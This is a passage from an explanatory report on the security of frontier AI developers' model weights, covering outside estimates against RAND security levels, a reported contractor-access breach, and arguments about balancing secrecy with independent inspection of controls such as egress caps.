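*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria each. This makes it harder for a company to rely on vague wording. A high score would be evidence that a policy is well written, but someone would still have to check whether the company followed it.

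### Outside estimates of the levels reached

Only two dated estimates use RAND's scale, and neither rests on a published audit. In May 2025, Thiergart placed most leading labs between SL2 and SL3. He thought a few might have started working towards SL4, while some were "at a much lower security point". In 2026, the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put leading companies broadly at SL3, which would leave them unprotected against attacks by states.

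The two estimates are consistent with some progress over the year, but people's impressions could easily differ by half a level. The essay also cites a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorized people used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The breach shows how a supplier can undo a developer's own controls, although reaching a model isn't the same as copying its weights.

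No leading developer appears to have published a RAND level that an outsider has confirmed. One Anthropic employee responded to doubts about whether the company meets its ASL-3 standard, saying their impression was that it is "highly protected" against the attackers in scope. The employee included among those attackers partner companies' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorized access to the weights. But the employee admitted not knowing all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls, which a customer would most want to know about a model that runs in someone else's datacenter.

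### Secrecy and verification

AI companies have good reasons not to publish everything about their security. A network diagram, a list of software versions, the traffic level that sets off an alarm or a list of unfixed weaknesses could save an attacker weeks of work. Giving outside evaluators access to an unreleased model also creates risk, because someone could steal their logins. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, matches different kinds of access to the risks they create and proposes security controls.

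The case for verification starts with the companies' incentives. Strong security is expensive and slows research, while claiming to have it costs almost nothing. If a company neglected security, its customers and the public might learn of it only after a theft, or never. Candid reporting doesn't fully solve this, because readers outside the company have no way to check whether a report omits the most serious problems. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was reassured overall by the August document, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

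How far openness conflicts with security depends on the information. A good security design should still work when the attacker knows it, which is why OpenTitan's developers publish theirs. A company risks little by stating which attackers it plans for, who has audited it and which systems the audit covered. Alarm thresholds and unfixed flaws are much more useful to a thief than to a customer, so it makes sense to show them only to inspectors bound to secrecy.

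RAND has compared several arrangements for inspecting AI security in the United States, including government-enforced standards, federal authorization, industry certification and self-regulation. It warns that overly strict rules could hold back innovation and shut out small firms, and that competition makes voluntary promises unreliable. An auditor hired by the company can start soonest but has a reason to keep its client happy. A government inspector is more independent and may know more about foreign spies, but some customers, especially abroad, won't want a government to have such access.

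Customers could learn far more about egress limits from a good inspection than from the words "egress controls". Anthropic's 2025 announcement gave no figure for its cap on outbound data. If the cap were 10 megabits per second, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take 18 and a half days. An inspector could confirm that a theft would take at least two weeks without revealing the exact cap or the alarm threshold.
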